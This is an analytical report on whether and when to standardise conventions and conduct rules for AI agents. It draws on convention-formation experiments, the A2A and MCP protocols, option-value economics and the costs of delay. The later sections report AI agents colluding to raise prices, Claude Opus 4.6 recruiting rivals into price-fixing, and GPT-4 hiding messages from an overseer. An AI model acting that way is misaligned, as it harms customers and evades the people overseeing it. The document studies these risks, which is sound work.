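| 10,000 simulated agents on a network with hubs (Passaro and colleagues, medians) | 3% if they are the hubs, 16% if placed at random, 35% if they are the least connected |

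The range is too wide for a rule of thumb. The 2% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a population of 48, where 2% is a single agent. The threshold also depends on the direction of change. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which a minority of 3% could move a population from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%.

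Short memories probably make these conventions more fragile than real ones. In the letter game, an agent that only cared about its points should change letters once more than half of its partners have done so, but much smaller groups often changed the convention. If 25% of the population is committed to a new letter, an agent that remembers five dealings has about a 10% chance of having met the new letter in most of them. It may then adopt the letter and pass it on. An agent that remembered hundreds of dealings would almost never be misled like this. A larger population doesn't seem to weaken the majority's hold. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's pull on an agent's opinion stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups went from 20 agents to 500.

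Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the original experiment shows conventions emerging. The models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its well-known result. The original team answered in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When asked, every model they tested described the game as one against a single partner, where the sensible plan is to repeat whatever worked. If agents had stuck to that plan, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. Agents that were merely following a script also would not have given way to a committed minority.

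The reply is convincing on these points, but Bin Tareaf's tests show that the result is sensitive to details. When each agent saw the names in its own random order instead of a shared order, seven of eight models still formed conventions every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order, so a shared order doesn't explain their result. Another model, Phi-3, formed conventions in 90% of runs when the agent's persona appeared as a sentence and in none when it appeared as a table.

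Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, raise a different worry, which is that the experimenters told the agents what to maximise. Someone who sends a real agent shopping may ask only for a good price, and the agent may also want to help the seller's agent, with no score for either aim. The experiments therefore show that agents can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but reveal little about which conventions they would form by themselves. This gap may not matter much for arbitrary labels, since agents in Minegishi and colleagues' experiments agreed without being rewarded for it, as did the 24 GPT-4o agents in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026). But an agent loses nothing by giving up a meaningless label, so it is much less certain how quickly agents would settle on a way of dividing money and how firmly they would hold to it.

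### Entrenchment in MCP and A2A

Agent protocols offer some evidence of how hard it is to switch once software depends on a standard. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now houses two of these protocols, MCP and A2A. Its guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), describes how the move from version 0.3 to 1.0 broke existing software. Version 1.0 renamed task states, so a program looking for "working" no longer recognised that state, now called "TASK_STATE_WORKING". It also changed the commands for sending messages and the way a program tells one type of content from another.

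A2A's software kits for developers include a compatibility mode for version 0.3, so that old and new agents can still communicate. But the project maintains kits for six programming languages and doesn't update them all at once. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification was final. During such a gap, some agents send messages in the old form and some in the new, and developers have to support both. The maintainers could evidently still change basic features in 2026, though this meant some months of extra work. A better measure of entrenchment will be how many agents still use version 0.3 a year or two from now.

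MCP has changed partly by addition. After its release in November 2024, contributors added support for OAuth, a common method of giving a program limited access to an account, according to an opinion post by Solenya. Adding an optional feature is easier than renaming an existing one, because old servers keep running. The drawback for security is that an old server without authorization stays that way until its owner updates it. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article, explains that MCP and A2A define how an agent presents its credentials but leave each company to decide what the agent may do and which other agents it may talk to.

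MCP's installed base is already large. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the catalogue AgentMarketIndex, listed 78,140 servers on December 5, 2026. The 24,806 servers whose downloads it could measure were downloaded 99 million times in 30 days, though this far exceeds the number of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Ten packages account for about 65% of the measured downloads. If their maintainers adopted a revision, much of the ecosystem would have it. Similarly, a convention changes more easily when a network's hubs change first.

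A2A's rise shows how expectations can shape adoption. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026) reports that A2A launched with more than 50 partner organisations and had more than 150 by July 2025. A month later, IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A instead of continuing to compete for users.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared package downloads, development activity and other public signs of adoption as of November 19, 2026. It found that communication between agents has largely converged on A2A, and access to tools on MCP, while identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two identity companies and so has an interest in describing that layer as unsettled. But the comparison also found that the most-downloaded identity effort was Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which doesn't use the decentralised technology that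 Edwards's hosts promote. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent making a request, but not whom the agent acts for.

New protocols still keep appearing. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) counts several, including Agentic Resource Discovery, a protocol for finding agents and tools, which authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with Edwards's finding, because announcements turned out to be a poor guide to use. A body that wants to shape message formats now has to work with the installed base of A2A and MCP, while one that wants to shape identity can still start almost from scratch. There is no de facto standard for conduct to displace, although each developer's agents already have bargaining habits from training.

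### Whether agents can translate and update their way out

People find it hard to switch keyboard layouts because they have to learn to type again. Software doesn't need this retraining, and language-model agents are unusually adaptable software. An agent could translate between an old format and a new one, or read the new specification and write the necessary code itself. On this view, settled practice among agents is fairly easy to change, and an early mistake does little harm.

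The A2A revision partly supports this, since its compatibility mode is a simple translator. The Agent Network Protocol, covered in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, goes further by having agents negotiate the meaning of their inputs and outputs, the limits of their authority and what to do when something fails. It has had little deployment so far, so nobody knows how well such negotiation works between rival companies' agents. Translation also requires someone to notice a difference. The two copies of Grok 3 that read their maze coordinates in opposite orders could easily have converted one order into the other, but neither detected the mismatch.

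Even a good translator may not make a convention easier to leave. Suppose that, in the earlier example, translation gives a mismatched pair some payoff instead of nothing. The table shows what share of the population must have moved from B to A before another agent gains by moving.

| Payoff to each agent in a mismatched pair | No switching cost | Switching cost of 0.5 | Switching cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
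| 0 (no translation) | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 65% |

When the switching cost is zero, translation lowers the threshold because the first agents to move lose less. At a switching cost of 0.5 it makes no difference, and at 0.8 it raises the threshold, because agents that stay behind can still deal with everyone who has moved and so have less reason to move themselves. Translation makes a divided population less wasteful, but it can also help an inferior convention survive. Entrenchment will be shallow only if switching itself takes little effort. Coding agents should reduce that effort, although they were in wide use by 2026 and the JavaScript kit still took four months.

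The argument that entrenchment is shallow is much weaker for conduct rules. A program can replace "working" with "TASK_STATE_WORKING" because the two mean the same thing, but it can't swap one view of a fair bargain for another this way. In the contract game, even if a perfect translator let each agent understand what the other wants and why, the agents would still have to decide which of them concedes.

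An agent could keep both an old conduct rule and a new one and use whichever its partner accepts, much like a compatibility mode in software. Supporting two message formats doesn't weaken an agent's bargaining position, but an agent that supports two conduct rules, like the flexible agents of Stastny and colleagues, gives way to inflexible partners. Developers therefore have a motive to drop one rule early, and they may not all drop the same one.

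Training also makes early practice hard to change. Anagnou and Salge distinguish goals that an agent has only while they are in its instructions from dispositions it acquired in training, which persist across contexts because they are part of the model's parameters. A developer can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but it is hard to predict whether the new instruction will override the disposition. In Anthropic's market for used belongings, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, by contrast, a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two models, and listing the two possible actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

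Individual agents change their behaviour readily, sometimes for no good reason, but developers lack a dependable way to make one specific change and keep everything else as it was. Retraining can alter a disposition more thoroughly. Anagnou and Salge report that instruction tuning, a later stage of training, sharply reduced two model families' tendency to go along with a wrong majority. But only someone with access to a model's parameters can retrain it, and they then have to test again how it bargains, forgives and retaliates. Copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep their old behaviour until whoever runs them replaces them.

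The other agents' expectations are even harder to update, because no single developer controls them. Suppose a new rule tells agents to overlook a first defection, while agents under the old rule exploit any partner that doesn't retaliate. The first developer to adopt the new rule exposes its agents to that exploitation until the others change too. In other cases, partners may punish an agent because its new behaviour looks like defection under the old rule. If a mismatch gives each side −1 instead of 0, the threshold in the example rises only from 40% to 43%. But the first agent to switch now sees its payoff fall from 2 to −1 instead of to 0, so a developer would need more confidence that others will follow before it went first.

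## What waiting is worth

Economists have studied when to act and when to wait since the 1970s, mostly for roads, factories and pollution. They found that when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming, it can be better to wait even if acting now looks profitable on average. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from deciding with that information, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

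### Forests, factories and bad news

Two articles introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural areas that people can preserve for now or develop for good. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

Suppose the road is worth 60 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The forest is worth 50 on average, so planners who go by averages build the road. If they wait until they know, they keep the forest when it is worth 100 and build the road when it isn't, which gives them 80 on average. Waiting gains them 20, minus whatever the road would have earned in the meantime. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions more often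 than they should, even if they don't mind risk.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives three conditions for this kind of gain in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. People tend to forget the last one, but if a standards body would know no more in 2028 than it does now, its uncertainty is no reason to wait.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983), Bernanke argues that investors should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

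One of Bernanke's examples is an economy that imports energy from a cartel that may not last. Suppose a machine that uses a lot of energy earns 10 a year if the cartel collapses and 5 if it survives, while an energy-saving machine earns 7 either way. Idle money earns nothing. Even so, if the cartel has an even chance of surviving the next year, and investors value next year's income at 90% of this year's, they do best to build nothing until they know more. Similarly, it can be right to wait before adopting either of two candidate standards, even when both are better than no standard.

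The 1983 article also contains Bernanke's "bad news principle", which Maoz (2004) examines in detail in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. Under this principle, whether to invest now or wait depends on how bad the possible bad news is. The size of the possible good news makes no difference, because an investor who waits can still build when good news comes and then earn the same high profits as one who built early.

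A factory example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) shows this in numbers. Fisher (1997) sets it out in general form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A factory makes one widget a year forever. This year's price is known, and next year the price rises or falls permanently. The table assumes, for illustration, that the factory costs 1,000, this year's price is 100 and the interest rate is 10%.

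| Price from next year on (equal chances) | Net value of building now | Net value of waiting a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 or 50 | 100 | 295 | 195 |
| 250 or 50 | 600 | 795 | 195 |
| 150 or 80 | 250 | 295 | 45 |

Raising the good price from 150 to 250 makes the factory far more valuable but leaves the gain from waiting at 195. Raising the bad price from 50 to 80 cuts the gain to 45. Even if a good standard would be enormously valuable, that is therefore a weak reason to set one early, unless much of the value would come during the wait.

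### A model with two periods

The model below applies the same reasoning to a standard. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

A standards body can adopt a standard at the start of period one or wait until the start of period two. It favours one candidate, which is right with probability *p*. In period two the right standard is worth *V* and a wrong one is worth nothing. In period one any standard yields *b*, compared with having none. At the end of period one, the body learns with probability *q* which standard is right. If it adopted a wrong standard early, it can then replace it at a cost of *S*, which is less than *V*. If it waited, it has to spend *E* to displace the practice that grew up in the meantime. The expected payoffs are:

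- **Acting now:** *b* + *pV* + (1 − *p*)*q*(*V* − *S*)
- **Waiting:** *qV* + (1 − *q*)*pV* − *E*

A body that acts gets *b* straight away. It then gets *V* if its favourite was right, and *V* − *S* if its favourite was wrong and it finds out. A body that waits gets *V* if it learns the truth. Otherwise it adopts its favourite and hopes for the best. In both cases it pays *E*. Subtracting one payoff from the other shows that waiting wins when

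*q*(1 − *p*)*S* > *b* + *E*.

The left side is the option value of waiting. As in Bernanke's rule, it is the chance that a mistake comes to light times the cost of undoing it. The right side is the cost of delay. *V* drops out because the timing doesn't change which standard is in use in period two. Whether it acts early or late, a body ends up with the right standard if it learns the truth and with its favourite if it doesn't.

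Let *p* be 0.6, *V* 100, *b* 10 and *E* 15, so that *b* + *E* is 25.

| *q* | *S* | *q*(1 − *p*)*S* | Payoff from acting | Payoff from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 85 | Act |
| 1 | 90 | 36 | 74 | 85 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 90 | 18 | 72 | 65 | Act |

If the body has a 40% chance of being wrong, it should still act now when correcting a mistake would cost 50. If a correction would cost 90, it should wait, but only if it will probably learn the truth in time. Even if it is certain to learn the truth in time (*q* = 1), at that correction cost (*S* = 90) waiting is better only if its chance of being right, *p*, is below about 72%.

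*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two measures of option value that are easy to confuse. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting when learning is possible. Fisher argued that the two are formally equivalent. In the middle row of the table, learning is worth 40 to a body that waits, because it raises the expected value of the standard from 60 to 100, but the net advantage of waiting is only 11. A body that cited the 40 as its reason to wait would overlook the losses from delay and its ability to learn and make corrections after acting.

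The assumption that a wrong standard is worthless is probably too harsh for many message formats. If the wrong standard were worth 80, replacing it for 50 or 90 would not be worthwhile, and a mistake would lose at most 20. The left side would then be at most 0.4 × 20 = 8, so acting would be better than waiting in all three rows. The assumption is also too harsh for the choice between the two principles in the contract game.

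A wrong conduct rule, on the other hand, can do harm from the start. Suppose that in period one a good rule on punishing defectors gains 10, but a bad one makes agents punish fair partners and loses 40. The expected benefit *b* is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10, which brings *b* + *E* down to 5. With everything else unchanged, waiting is now better in all three rows.

### When learning depends on use

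So far the body has had the same chance of learning the truth whether it acted or waited. In practice these chances differ. Let *q_e* be the chance of learning after adopting early and *q_w* the chance of learning while waiting. The condition for waiting becomes

(1 − *p*)[*q_e S* + (*q_w* − *q_e*)*V*] > *b* + *E*.

With *S* at 90 and both probabilities at 0.9, the left side is 32.4 and the body should wait. If *q_w* is 0.6 instead, because some evidence appears only when agents use a standard, the left side falls to 20.4 and the body should act.

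The decision changed because waiting became less informative, not because the body learns more from use. If *q_e* were also 0.6, the left side would be 21.6, which still favours acting. What the body learns from use is worth little when a correction costs 90, because replacing a wrong standard then gains only 10. It is worth more when a correction costs 50. With *q_w* at 0.6, raising *q_e* from 0.6 to 0.9 then lowers the left side from 12 to 6. The chance to learn from use is therefore a good argument for adopting a standard only if the correction cost is fairly low.

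An early standard can also hide evidence about how agents behave without it. Suppose *S* is 50 and the chance of learning is 0.9 while waiting but only 0.5 after acting. The left side is then 26, so the body should wait, though only by a narrow margin. If acting hid no evidence, both chances would be 0.9, the left side would be 18, and the body should act.

The two chances will differ between layers of a standard. The maze tests exposed the problem of unstated coordinates without a standard in place. Learning how companies adapt to agents would probably require observing real markets, although those markets might not need a standard.

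### Lock-in on both sides

In Arrow and Fisher's example only development was irreversible, so the planners could preserve the land now and change their minds later. Climate policy is harder because both choices have permanent effects. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) explains that a government that expects to learn more about warming may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves irreversible, but also to spend less on pollution-control equipment, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) points out that standard cost-benefit analysis overlooks both effects. Ignoring the sunk cost of a policy biases the analysis towards adopting it now, and ignoring the permanence of the damage biases it against doing so.

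Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the general argument in the 1974 articles doesn't establish a case for stronger climate action now, although many economists had read the articles that way. Earlier work had proved that the prospect of learning calls for more caution under some conditions and less under others, but even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set of conditions. For most parameter values in their own numerical model, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today.

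Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, found instead that the build-up of gases affected the best policy more than sunk equipment did. But the decision-makers in their model can't act on new information, so this result doesn't settle how the prospect of learning should affect policy. For standards, too, one has to compare how hard it would be to undo the effects of acting early and of waiting.

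An early standard can become hard to change, but so can the practice that grows up without one, so showing the first danger isn't enough to justify waiting. In the two-period model, *S* measures the first danger and *E* the second. If *E* is at least as large as *S* and an early standard brings any benefit, waiting is never better, because a body that waits is certain to incur *E*, while a body that acts incurs *S* only if its standard was wrong and it finds out. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 1, that happens 40% of the time, so waiting is better only if *S* is more than 2.5 times the sum of *b* and *E*.

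This comparison slightly overstates the cost of delay, because practice sometimes settles on the right answer by itself. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the expected cost of displacing it would be 7.5 instead of 15. In the first row of the table, where *q* is 1 and *S* is 50, the cost of delay would fall to 17.5, below the option value of 20, so the body should wait. It may be possible to estimate this chance in advance for some conventions, since large simulated populations of a given model tended to settle on the same word every time.

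Climate economists also considered policies that commit a government to less. Kolstad's companion article, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it keeps more flexibility. A standard with an expiry date would similarly lower *S*.

### Models of regulating a technology while learning about it

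Since 2023 economists have applied these ideas to AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there is no flaw.

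In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology has a 20% initial chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. These figures imply that the chance of a flaw falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the yearly damage in each sector is one to five times what the sector produces. The best policy is gradual adoption, which takes about 40 years to complete if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. When the damage is small compared with output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

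These results depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that have gone ahead.

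Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 30, with no discounting. A regulator who can't learn should adopt only if the chance of harm is below a third. If the regulator learns by doing and can reverse the decision, full adoption is worth trying if the chance of harm is no more than half. At 40%, the regulator expects to lose 2 in the first period but gain 6 in the second, because use will continue only if the technology proves safe.

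If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes confident regulators more careful and wary ones bolder. A regulator who couldn't learn would adopt fully at a 30% chance of harm and not at all at 35%. One who learns by doing should begin with 58% of uses at a 30% chance of harm and 46% at 35%. The table gives Gans's general results, where an optimist is a regulator who would adopt even with no prospect of learning.

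| How the regulator learns | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect on early adoption if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab | None | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Gans thinks learning in the lab works best when conditions there resemble those outside, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. On that view, advance tests should be a better guide to message formats than to bargaining between rival companies' agents.

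Neither model is about standards. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay means that fewer sectors use the new technology. But when a standards body delays, companies keep deploying agents and their practices become more settled, so the 40-year figure doesn't support setting standards late. If governments or companies slowed the deployment of agents, *E* would probably grow more slowly, and a standards body would lose less by waiting.

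Another of their results applies better to standards for agents. A regulator can improve on unregulated adoption by letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeping it out of high-risk ones until the danger looks smaller. A standards body could adopt a conduct rule first for small purchases, where a mistake costs little, and wait before extending it to large contracts.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a middle course in which a developer tries out a system on a limited number of users. The chance of learning about its risks rises with the size of the trial, but less than proportionally. For example, a trial a quarter of the size needed for certainty might have a 50% chance of revealing them. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should first either allow immediate release or require a trial, and after a trial either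 approve the system or withdraw it. Taxes on expected or actual harm don't work as well, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe their beliefs.

A standards body could run a trial while it waits. In the earlier example, where *S* was 90, *q_e* 0.9 and *q_w* 0.6, acting was better. If a trial with a few volunteer developers raised *q_w* to 0.75, the left side would rise from 20.4 to 26.4, and waiting would be slightly better as long as running the trial subtracted less than 1.4 from that. Unlike the regulator, a standards body usually can't require a trial or make anyone withdraw a product, so developers would need a reason to volunteer.

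### Several parties, strategic delay and later dates

The two-period model has a single decision-maker that bears every cost, whereas real standards need the agreement of developers who bear different shares. A company whose practice has become common might bear most of *E*, while its smaller rivals would get most of the benefit. Even developers who agree on every cost may disagree about timing, because they give different values to *p*. With *q* at 1 and *S* at 90, a developer that is 80% sure of the favoured standard should want to adopt it now, since 0.2 × 90 is only 18, while one that is 60% sure should want to wait. For conduct rules, developers may also disagree about what makes a standard right.

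Delay can also be strategic. If an early trial costs a developer 5 and the information is worth 3 to each of ten developers, the trial is worth 30 to the group, but no developer will pay for it alone because each would rather wait for another's results. The body then learns less by waiting than it could, and *q_w* is lower than the question's technical difficulty would suggest. A developer that profits from the current practice has another motive to call for more study, since each year of delay makes that practice harder to displace. Observers can't easily tell this motive from honest caution.

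A body that has waited once can wait again, but the figures will have changed. Suppose it reaches the end of 2028 without an answer, and another two years would give it a 50% chance of finding one. Over those two years, *E*, the cost of displacing existing practice, would rise from 15 to 35. With *p* still at 0.6 and *S* at 90, the option value of waiting again is 18. The cost of waiting is 30, which is the 10 in lost benefits plus the 20 increase in *E*. The body should therefore adopt its favourite now, even though it knows no more than when it decided to wait.

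## What delay costs

The two-period model used an invented figure of 25 for the cost of delay. Nobody has measured the real cost, but there is evidence on what contributes to it. Without shared rules, some deals between agents fail or go badly, some agents learn to cooperate against their customers, and some may commit themselves too early. How much this matters depends on how many people use agents and how fast the agents are changing.

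### Harm and lost trade

Agents that can spend money reached a mass market in late 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September. Muse can send emails, book travel and make purchases (Chowdhury, *Meta launches Muse AI in US*, 2026), and it also negotiates (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI announced that a similar assistant, Dots, was now available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and on by default for enterprise customers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2026).

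The number of accounts probably overstates regular use. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026), a summary of a newsletter, gives an estimate of 642,000 daily users on US phones within 12 days of the launch. People also still approve many of the purchases. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) describes a feature that lets US subscribers complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval, and Muse shows an approval card before consequential actions. Approval limits the damage from any one purchase, but the user sees the offer the agent chose and may not see better ones it ignored.

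Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures between agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, those with different goals can end up in conflict, and those that ought to compete can collude. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the two trained on different conventions failed in 31. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it, so a standards body would have gained little by studying the question for longer.

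Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives conflict with what people want. If that is right, the lack of a standard message format should do less harm per interaction over time, while the lack of a conduct rule may do more.

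An AI assistant could create conflict by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One user doing this would be a nuisance, but thousands would leave restaurants with empty tables. In a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

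The best-documented incidents between automated agents involve programs much simpler than language-model agents. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices and raised a biology textbook to $24 million, which did no harm. In the more serious Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9% before it recovered most of the loss that afternoon. There is much less public evidence of harm from interactions between rival companies' language-model agents, so any estimate of the total harm so far would be a guess.

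Trade that never takes place is even harder to count. *Position* gives the example of an airline's booking agent that can select seats but uses a protocol that other companies' assistants don't support. It compared eight agent protocols and frameworks and found that none worked with the others. Connecting every pair would take 28 translators. This problem has probably eased since, because Edwards found that messaging between agents has largely converged on A2A.

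Other trade fails because a company blocks an agent from its site. Amazon blocked Muse soon after the launch, citing data security, according to ClawBeat. A standard on what a visiting agent may see and do might have met that concern. But it would not have helped if Amazon also wanted to keep shoppers on its own pages, so delay may not account for all of the lost trade.

Delaying a bargaining standard loses only the gains that the standard could have recovered, which may be much less than the total lost to failed bargains. Suppose a buyer values an item at anything from $0 to $100, the seller's cost lies in the same range, all amounts are equally likely, and neither side knows the other's figure. If the seller names the price, the two get 75% of the possible gains from trade on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can raise this to 100% if taking part is voluntary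 and nobody subsidises the deal. The best possible rule gets about 84%. The two sides can reach that by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. Waiting for that rule therefore loses about 9% of the possible gains, rather than the full 25% missed when the seller names the price. More capable agents won't remove the rest of the loss by default, because it comes from each side's incentive to hide what it would accept.

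### Cooperation at customers' expense

Sellers' agents can also learn to cooperate with each other at customers' expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) tested simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. Each program saw the previous round's prices, experimented at random and gradually settled on what had earned it most. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. On a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, pairs of programs typically reached 70% to 90%. In the main set-up, two programs reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

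When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both raised their prices again over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish a defector and then resume cooperating. A conduct rule might require exactly this behaviour in other settings, but here it meant that customers paid higher prices.

The programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, suggests that real sellers can still get that far. Assad and colleagues (2020) didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. According to Hammond and colleagues' summary of the results, margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors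 and by 28% in markets with two stations.

Margins rose 28% where both stations had adopted the software but didn't change where only one had. Better demand prediction should have raised a lone adopter's margins too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The study's main weakness is that it infers the adoption dates.

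Language models need much less time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents price competing products for 300 rounds. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices ended up well above the competitive level. Another version of the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were then lower, but still above the competitive level. Small differences in wording that regulators are unlikely to check can therefore affect what customers pay.

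More recent agents have colluded openly. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited competing agents into fixing prices. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Banning such agreements wouldn't be enough, though. Brown and MacKay (2023) showed in a theoretical model that prices can rise without any agreement when a seller's software responds quickly and predictably to its rivals, because a rival then gains less by cutting its price.

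Collusion may also become harder to detect. Hammond and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time and GPT-2 never did. Some countermeasures are simple. Cartea and colleagues (2022) found that allowing only larger price steps can obstruct collusion, but researchers have tried such measures only in narrow economic settings.

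A badly designed cooperation standard could make collusion worse. Contracts and mediators worked best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, and both would also help sellers keep prices high. Delay hurts customers only if the eventual standard distinguishes cooperation that benefits everyone affected from cooperation at someone else's expense.

### Commitment races

Agents can use commitments to cooperate, but each may gain by committing before the other does. In the contract game, the first agent does better if both sign B, and the second does better if both sign S. If the first agent irrevocably binds itself to B and the second finds out before choosing, the second does best to sign B and accept a payoff of 1. If the second agent binds itself to S first, the first has to settle for 2. If each binds itself to its preferred contract before learning what the other has done, both get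 nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that powerful AI systems might rush to make commitments while they know little, even though they would all do better if they learned more first. The argument concerns agents that judge every choice only by its expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in, and gives in whenever it faces a credible threat. What each agent knows about the other when it decides matters more than which one commits first in time. An agent that commits before learning about its rival can't be swayed by the rival's commitments, so each agent has a reason to commit early.

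In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. Even intelligent systems could fail to foresee this, because the race to commit first pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to. Software can also bind itself by changing its own code, which makes extreme commitments easier to make and easier for others to believe than they are among people, who rarely carry out ruinous threats.

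One answer is for agents to make early commitments unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the first thinks an even split is fair. If its rival has committed to taking $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise lets the deal fail. The rival then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half.

This defence prevents small disagreements from turning into wars, but some deals still fail when both sides are sincere. If each agent believes it deserves $6, the responding agent will accept a demand for $6 only about two-thirds of the time. A standard that defined the fair share would save the other third of these deals, and developers may agree on one more easily before they know which side their agents will usually be on. The defence also doesn't stop a rival that committed itself to a threat long ago, expecting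 others to give in, and now carries it out at a loss.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, suggested that an agent avoid predicting the other side until it has made its own commitment. An update a few days later acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw but kept a narrower claim, that the proposed solution stops a slight overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Another possible rule is a compulsory pause during which agents announce their commitments and can still withdraw them after seeing the others'. That rule would need to avoid starting a new race over who withdraws last.

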